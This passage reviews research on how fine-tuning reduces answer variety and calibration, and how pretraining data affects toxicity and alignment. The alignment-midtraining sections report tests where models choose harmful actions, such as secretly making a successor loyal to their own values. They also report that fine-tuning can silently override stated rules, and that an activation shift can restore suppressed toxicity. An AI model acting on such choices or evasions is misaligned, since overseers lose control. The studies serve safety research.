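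Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on what happens during training. In their simplified model, each outcome has a probability p and an advantage a, which is its reward minus the average reward, and

rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Suppose the model writes "1" 60% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and something invalid 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so both numbers have an advantage of 0.1, and the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. As the lead of "1" grows, the updates become more unequal. An accidental early lead for "2" would grow in the same way. The paper calls collapse inevitable even with equal rewards, but its equation implies that the drift slows as invalid outputs disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero. A KL penalty should also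 pull the ratio back towards its starting value if training lasts long enough.

The same amplification makes a model's answers reflect the majority's preference almost entirely when raters disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that this can also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems avoid coordinates, the model may avoid them every time, even on a problem that only coordinates can solve. Some amplification is useful because following the majority filters out random rating errors. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement probably came from such errors.

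### A preference for typical text

Raters may also favour familiar text for its own sake. Psychologists have long found that people judge familiar, easily processed statements to be truer and better. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = true quality + α · ln p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model raises each p₀(y) to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, two answers of equal quality at 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. If α is ten times β, they end up at 99% and 1%. Typicality works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

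To test for this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct in the HelpSteer dataset. Raters still tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both far from zero.

It is harder to say how much of the collapse this preference causes. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go straight into it. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case raters are right to prefer it.

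Fine-tuning data can also teach a model to favour particular characters and settings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters: the base model, the Think and Instruct versions after each of their three training stages, and six "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 15 tasks included three summarisation tasks (Reddit posts, CNN/DailyMail and XSum), code, maths, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt at temperature 0.6. They removed any written-out reasoning and used another model to estimate how much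 the final answers differed in meaning.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

All the percentages are shares of the base model's variety. On another measure, the base model's 16 answers were as varied as about 3.4 completely different answers, and those of the finished Think and Instruct models were as varied as about 1.8. The wording did not become more uniform. In stories, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think model while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more similar even though their phrasing became more varied.

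Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the data. Two related models wrote the answers for Think's supervised stage, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and restored a good part of what was lost. Differences in data may also explain why the loss appears at different stages in different studies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

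The evidence on data is indirect because the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain written-out reasoning, and because Instruct had an extra round of supervised training. The two versions ended with about the same variety, so broader data seems to have only delayed the loss.

Reasoning before answering was not the cause of the lower variety either. When the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning, the answers were no more varied on most tasks, and only slightly more varied for stories and instructions about format. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 18%.

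### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

A loss of variety is welcome if the missing answers were wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among its correct ones. The table shows how much of the loss was narrowing among correct answers, with the rest coming from the removal of wrong ones.

| Task | Share that was real narrowing |
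|---|---|
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Repeated attempts help less when a model's answers vary less. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, raised the base model's score on grade-school maths by 24 points with 16 attempts, but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

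Stories have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 mini compared them. It chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of cases, even though the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 had fallen from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. For news summaries, win rates were 26% to 48% for the base model and 83% to 95% after fine-tuning.

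The fine-tuned model is therefore better for someone who wants one good story or summary, but it may not be for someone who wants 16 different story ideas. Some of the base model's variety, though, probably came from stories that ignored the prompt. Losing variety is harder to defend on contested topics. On PRISM, a set of questions about such topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its answers still often contradicted one another, and we can't tell from the measurements which points of view disappeared.

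### Larger models and narrower data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger models generally lost more variety in fine-tuning than smaller ones. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the fine-tuned versions, the larger models generally wrote less varied stories.

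Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits its fine-tuning data more closely, including that data's narrow range of content. Their training runs support this. Models that better predicted new examples of the fine-tuning data wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, seem to contradict this. They measure the chance that two independent answers from a model to the same prompt match, and divide it by the same figure for human answers. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. If people use "big" and "large" 60% and 40% of the time, two of their choices match in 52% of cases. If a model uses them 92% and 8% of the time, two of its choices match in 85% of cases, so the ratio is 1.6.

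The researchers tested four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large surveys, three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared program structure, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs were more varied than those of human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the survey ratios close to 1. It also moved the programming ratios towards 1, lowering those above it and raising those below it.

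Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's and the humans' chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a difference of at most 0.1. A model that fits the human distribution almost perfectly must therefore give answers about as varied as the humans' answers.

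The two studies are compatible if supervised fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training examples. Survey answers from thousands of people vary more than model answers written in one helpful style. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a narrow task, so they did not show that a general chatbot can regain its variety. More data also does not remove the effect of preference training, because the training objective itself favours less variety.

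### Variety on request

A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default but should stop when it learns that the user is vegan. In their experiments, they trained models to take one side in everyday dilemmas. With supervised fine-tuning, the models took that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They more gradually lost their initial ability to take either side on request. With RLHF and DPO, models lost more of this ability when the KL penalty was weaker.

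The damage appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple choice. Some versions no longer chose the opposing option when asked to, but could still argue for it in their own words. Since the model's default answer shifts early in training, stopping soon afterwards may preserve much of its ability to adapt.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls even when asked to choose among options with equal probability, although they could describe the right probabilities. On some prompts, the odds in favour of that option were more than a million to one (a gap of over 14 in log-probability). Sampling at a temperature of 2 would halve the log-probability gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

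### Getting variety back

A higher temperature also damages longer texts. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO-trained model writing about a doctor at temperature 1.4 produced non-words and fragments of code by the second sentence. They instead divide the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part rewards variety, and the other keeps the text probable under the starting model. In 100 short stories about a doctor and a relative, this method varied the doctor's name and the family relationship with far fewer garbled words than a higher temperature produced. In theory, a large enough weight on variety makes the model give answers in proportion to the raters' preferences, but quality fell at that setting, and a compromise between variety and quality worked best.

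GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that each good but uncommon answer gets just enough extra to cancel the starting model's preference. In the "big" and "large" example with β = 0.05, "large" would get an extra 0.05 · ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.02 points, and the two words would become equally likely. In many runs of the number experiment with this method, the model wrote 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative questions, models trained this way gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 after ordinary GRPO. These models also scored higher on a separate reward model, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

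Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the fraction of sampled answers that share its outcome. If six of eight correct answers use one method and two use another, each answer in the larger group gets a reward of 1.33 and each in the smaller group gets 4, so both methods earn 8 in total. This approach requires deciding when two answers count as the same, which is easier for a maths problem than for a story.

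Springer and colleagues intervene earlier, adding a short description of each document's topic and contents to the pretraining text. Fine-tuning examples also include descriptions, but the loss excludes them, so the model should keep the wide range of descriptions it learned in pretraining. When it answers a request, it first writes a description and then a text to match. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and base models.

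The simplest remedy needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers and the probability of each, a method they call **verbalized sampling**. The table gives variety scores out of 100, averaged across the models they tested.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

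Just asking for five answers produced more than half of the gain, and nearly all of it for jokes. Human raters also found the answers more varied with verbalized sampling than with either of the other requests. Changes at the time of use appear to undo part of the collapse. In one test verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, while Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories at once still left a gap. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that such changes can't undo the collapse, but they tested only switching off the reasoning.

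### Why confidence stops matching accuracy

A model is **calibrated** if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because it minimizes log loss. Suppose a model puts 70% on one of two possible answers but is right only 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

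The same reasoning can apply to an answer's meaning as well as to single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question and used another model to group those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

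Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Fine-tuned models were not reliably calibrated with any form of answer. To correct its confidence during training, a model must predict how likely it is to end up with each answer before it begins writing. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is easy for a short answer and hard when the answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written. They prove part of this explanation and support the rest with experiments.

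Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to be calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If a right answer earns 1 point, sampling in those proportions earns 0.52 points on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards that answer every time, though it is still right only 60% of the time. A smaller shift, from 60% to 92% as in the example of the two synonyms, would still make the model overconfident by 32 percentage points if it happened to a factual answer. Slocum and colleagues also connect the loss of variety to overconfidence, and their method for preserving variety improved calibration on multiple-choice tests.

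The loss of calibration after fine-tuning has been known since 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented it. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that the report did not examine how the model's probabilities had changed.

Newer tests show the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of six models using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but calibration error by 13.1. Adding the usual chat markers raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and the error by another 2.7. The chat format may have this effect because fine-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from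 a user, a reason cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). That paper also attributes the problem to developers not measuring calibration and to benchmarks that reward guessing.

Fine-tuning can reward calibration as well as accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes sampling a group of answers to each question, rewarding the correct ones as usual, and adding a reward based on how well agreement among the answers tracks correctness. Correct answers should then agree with one another more than wrong ones do, so a user who samples several answers can treat disagreement as a warning.

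## Can the faults be prevented in pretraining, and does the effect last?

Fine-tuning suppresses many of the faults a model learns from web text, but it also makes answers less varied and too confident. Better pretraining would leave fewer faults for fine-tuning to correct. Developers can remove bad text from the corpus, label it, rewrite it, or keep it so that the model learns to recognise it. Most experiments concern toxic (rude or hateful) text, because a classifier can score it automatically.

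### Removing bad text

Models can write toxic text even after a harmless prompt. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had several models continue the first half. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gave it a score of at least 0.5. When GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of a harmless prompt, at least one was toxic 48% of the time. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would be about 2.6%. For GPT-3, a far larger model, the 48% figure rose to 50%.

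The team then trained GPT-2 further on documents that the classifier rated as non-toxic, which lowered the figure from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. Banning a list of swear words during generation lowered it only from 48% to 43%. The choice of training text therefore affects how toxic the output is, but GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of filtering the text before pretraining.

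Filtering has drawbacks. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers also systematically overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. A filter built on such a classifier removes harmless writing by and about these groups. The training data then contains fewer ordinary, friendly uses of African American English, which could strengthen the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found.

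### Keeping some of it

A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that the rarer a pattern was in the training data, the more its direction overlapped with others. If toxicity overlaps with harmless concepts, suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. More toxic training text might reduce this overlap and so make toxicity easier to suppress.

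To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on C4, a filtered web corpus. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, so that it made up from 0% to 25% of each version's training data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

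| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
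| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, as expected of a model that predicts its training data well. After each of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean-text model.

The DPO results are the best evidence, because the two models' log loss on ordinary web text stayed almost equal (2.73 with 4chan and 2.71 without). Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered clean model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. The 4chan model then scored far lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but had no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

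Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares. The best share may well differ for larger models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. Their explanation is less certain than the result, because simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the model's internal values were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in a model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The team studied only toxicity, so other faults may behave differently.

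### Labelling it

With labels, a model can learn from bad text without imitating it by default. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of building judgments of text into pretraining. The best overall was **conditional training**, which works as follows:

1. Split each document into sentences, or each program into lines.
2. Score every piece with a program, such as a toxicity classifier.
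3. Put a "good" marker before each piece that reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
4. Pretrain on the marked text with the ordinary log loss.
5. Start each generation with the "good" marker.

The model still learns to predict the whole corpus, but it also learns what tends to follow each marker. Suppose 1,000 sentences contain the word "definitely", and 100 of them misspell it as "definately". A classifier puts the bad marker on 90 of those 100 and mistakenly on 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 865 sentences with the good marker, of which 10 contain the misspelling. A perfect predictor would therefore misspell the word about 1.2% of the time after the good marker, compared with 10% without markers. Deleting the 135 sentences with the bad marker would also give 1.2%, but the model couldn't learn anything else from them. The classifier's mistakes limit the improvement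 with either method.

Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. They also tested for personal information and for violations of PEP 8, a Python style guide. The PEP 8 task is the closest of the three to careless writing, and filtering produced the fewest violations. But on both the personal information and PEP 8 tasks, filtering moved the model furthest from a much more capable one, which the team used as a sign of lost ability. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding, but the resulting models were worse at writing working programs and produced less varied text.

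The same classifiers labelled the training text and scored the output, so a model could write toxic text that the classifiers miss and still score well. Conditional training also didn't fully protect the models from deliberate attacks. The researchers used another model to search for prompts that provoke bad replies, and the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

Labelling worked best when it was used from the start of training. Models that switched to conditional training only for the last part of training scored no better, and sometimes far worse, than models that used it throughout. Gehman and colleagues also saw little benefit when they added toxicity labels while training GPT-2 further. The share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 44%. But they labelled whole documents, and Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual sentences works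 much better, so the late start may not be the only reason for the small benefit.

### Rewriting and judging it

Rewriting a toxic passage can remove the abuse and keep the information. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a collection of hate speech, using a smaller model trained on the originals to identify words to avoid. They generated several versions of each passage and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on the rewritten text, its chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 18%. However, the classifier used to measure this result had also helped to choose the rewrites, and GPT2-XL had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the experiment did not test whether rewriting can prevent toxicity in pretraining.

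Researchers at Meta have combined rewriting with preference training. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use an existing fine-tuned model to guide the pretraining of a new one:

1. Cut a document into chunks of 128 tokens, and treat one chunk as the continuation of the text before it.
2. Collect alternatives to that chunk. These can include the original, a rewrite by the existing model and up to 16 attempts by the model in training.
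3. Have the existing model judge the alternatives for quality, factual accuracy or safety.
4. Train the new model with DPO on the best and worst alternatives, or with log loss on the best one alone.

The text before the chunk is left unchanged, even if it is abusive, so the model is trained to continue bad text with good text. A filtered corpus contains few examples of this. Such training might have helped Codex, which wrote worse code after buggy examples.

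The team mostly used a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters and trained it further with one aim at a time.

| Aim and measure | Starting model | Ordinary further pretraining | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: wins against the starting model | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factual accuracy: average score | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety: average score | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Factual accuracy rose by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% compared with the starting model. Training for one did not achieve the other, so a developer who wants both has to reward both.

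These gains depend heavily on the judge. For quality and factual accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B both chose the training examples and judged most of the final tests, so part of the improvement may reflect its preferences. Tests with fixed answers show smaller gains. Training for factual accuracy raised the score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 22.4 to 27.7, and training for quality raised the average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning from 47.6 to 50.8. The safety result is more convincing because a different model, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, chose the training examples.

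Tan and colleagues also tried training the model on its own attempts without a judge. It ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols and won at most 2% of comparisons. Those strings were harmless, so a safety score alone would not reveal the failure. In models trained from scratch, imitating rewrites provided nearly all the safety gain, raising the score from 85.2 to 96.7, but wins against the original Llama only rose from 1.3% to 1.6%. Most of the gain in quality came from judging. Adding a judge and the model's own attempts raised wins to 32.4% and safety to 97.5.

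Judging takes a lot of compute. Comparing 16 attempts with one another takes 120 judgments for a single chunk, and comparing each attempt with just one other needs fewer judgments but gave worse results. Using a judge also brings the risks of preference training into pretraining. If the judge scores long answers or a particular style higher, the new model will learn that bias from the whole corpus.

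### Does the difference survive fine-tuning?

Most people use models only after fine-tuning, which might erase the effects of changes to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility using text about AI. Web pages contain many stories and discussions of AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that predicts web text well may therefore predict similar behaviour from the assistant when a prompt includes "You are an AI assistant".

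The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first corpus was ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed and replaced about 9% of the data to leave out most text about AI. The other two were ordinary text plus about 1% of documents written by language models, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other. The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

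| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so with 45%, the ordinary model barely favoured the good action. The result of adding documents about well-behaved AI is much clearer. The added documents included about 2,800 for each covered scenario, which resembles teaching to the test, but the effect was almost as large on scenarios the documents didn't cover.

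All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, which followed Olmo 3's supervised stage and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

The model that had read about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before fine-tuning, but afterwards it made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with the 4chan model, familiarity with bad behaviour made the behaviour easier to train out. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up their work. In most of OpenAI's settings, documents about badly behaved AI led to the same improvements as documents about well-behaved AI. Part of the benefit may therefore come from familiarity with the subject, however the AI in the documents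 behaves. But familiarity can't explain everything, because some of Tice and colleagues' other models, which read the bad examples only late in training, stayed worse after fine-tuning.

In the test, models chose between two written options, and these choices may not predict how they would act in a long task. The team trained each model only once. The well-behaved documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or resistance to shutdown, so little of the fine-tuning trained the models to behave differently in the scenarios that the team tested.

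### When fine-tuning pulls the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when fine-tuning does give a reason to change. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter. The charter, which never mentions cost, assigns each voyage to a qualified crew that has had little work that year. Another set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

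The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, mixed with ordinary midtraining text. After a general round of fine-tuning, they trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 (2%) of the training examples favoured price over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

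That 2% was important because only those examples distinguished between the two rules, and they all favoured price. The other 8,028 examples fitted both rules equally well, so they provided no evidence for one over the other. Real fine-tuning data probably contains similar accidental signals, as when raters reward answers that agree with a user's mistake.

Talking to the models would not have revealed the change. Models trained on the charter could recite it whether or not their fine-tuning had included the 164 examples, and both groups said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

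Midtraining also helped only partly with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The charter has seven clauses, and in another experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a separate test with an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before it.

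The type of fine-tuning mattered too. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. With written-out reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI also found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when models learn to reason, and it saw no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

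Midtraining works better when fine-tuning supports it. Anthropic first trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about their intended behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour. These models did better than models trained on the examples alone, at every number of examples the company tried, from 1,250 to 80,000.

The evidence so far fits a pattern in which earlier training determines the behavior that fine-tuning doesn't address, and fine-tuning overrides earlier training where the two conflict. Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning barely covered the tested scenarios, so the difference between their models lasted. Preference training also keeps the starting model's relative odds of answers that earn equal rewards.

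In one study, however, the effect did not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers instead. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

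The amount of text may explain the difference. The documents contained about 5 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Tice and colleagues added, and the training changed only a small set of added parameters. The 77% is also partly due to quantity, because the question-and-answer version provided only 0.19 million tokens to learn from. But extra text did not protect the charter model. In Baines and colleagues' tests, the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than large changes in the amount of midtraining.

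### How much of the base model remains

Fine-tuning often leaves a model's parameters almost unchanged, as in the models that Yahia and colleagues tested for stereotypes. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found the same in Gemma-2-2B's output layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each token. For each of the main directions in this layer, Miyashita listed the tokens whose scores it raises most. The lists were the same before and after fine-tuning.

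In Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning changed the output layer considerably, but the layer still contained several groups of words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. This is weak evidence of bad behaviour, because a model needs tokens for offensive words even to recognise them, and other layers determine when it uses them. Their persistence suggests, however, that fine-tuning leaves the means of producing such text in place.

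Other studies also suggest that what a model learns in pretraining can persist through later training. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which DPO trained a model to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text but didn't remove that mechanism, and a simple shift in the model's internal numerical values brought the toxicity back. Tice and colleagues cite findings by Ji and colleagues that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

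This is compatible with the charter experiment, in which 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens, because changing what a model does by default is much easier than removing what it can do. The charter model could still reproduce its rules after it had stopped following them. Similarly, a fine-tuned chatbot may avoid insults in ordinary use and still produce them after an unusual prompt or another round of training.

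### When to intervene

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests followed by refusals. They added this material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until it was added, the models were trained only on safe text.

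With ordinary sampling, the base models that started receiving this material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which can weaken a model's safeguards, starting at 20% worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model should learn general language and facts first, so that safety training can build on them.

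Starting early worked better with a different decoding method, SafeBeam. In some runs, the team also inserted a special token at random points in harmful text. During generation, SafeBeam keeps several partial texts and drops those after which the model assigns a high probability to that token. The method depends on a strong link between the token and harmful content, and a model that sees the token throughout pretraining has more chances to learn that link.

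Adding documents about well-behaved AI late in training can also be enough. Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training. After fine-tuning, harmful choices were just two percentage points more common than when the documents were added throughout, which required about eleven times as much extra text. Developers can therefore improve an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

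The best time to intervene probably depends on the method. Labels train the model on a distinction that applies across the whole corpus, which may be why Korbak and colleagues got the best results by using them from the start. Documents about a particular kind of behaviour can come later.

### Should developers filter the corpus?

The studies seem to conflict on whether filtering pretraining data helps. Removing text about AI lowered harmful choices in Tice and colleagues' base model from 45% to 31%. But Sam and colleagues' least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text, and including a moderate amount of 4chan data made Li and colleagues' model easier to improve.

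The studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Sam and colleagues' main comparison didn't include a model trained on ordinary, unfiltered text, so it can't show whether filtering makes a model less safe than doing nothing. It does show that careful explanations of harmful material work better than leaving the material out. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI helped far more than filtering, and that combining the two worked about as well as the documents alone. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and filtered text may contain no such examples.

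The right choice also depends on the fault. A model has to recognise insults to avoid them in unfamiliar situations, so it needs some examples. But a model that never learned dangerous technical knowledge can't reveal it, whatever the prompt. Tice and colleagues cite experiments in which strict filtering left models ignorant of chosen technical subjects, and they consider filtering useful for such cases. Garbled text can be removed with almost no loss, because in the experiments with random tokens, damaged samples were about as useful as no text at all.

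Filtering makes most sense for a base model that people will use directly, since Li and colleagues' 4chan model was more toxic until they detoxified it. For a model that will go through DPO, their results support keeping some toxic text, though they tested this only at 1 billion parameters.
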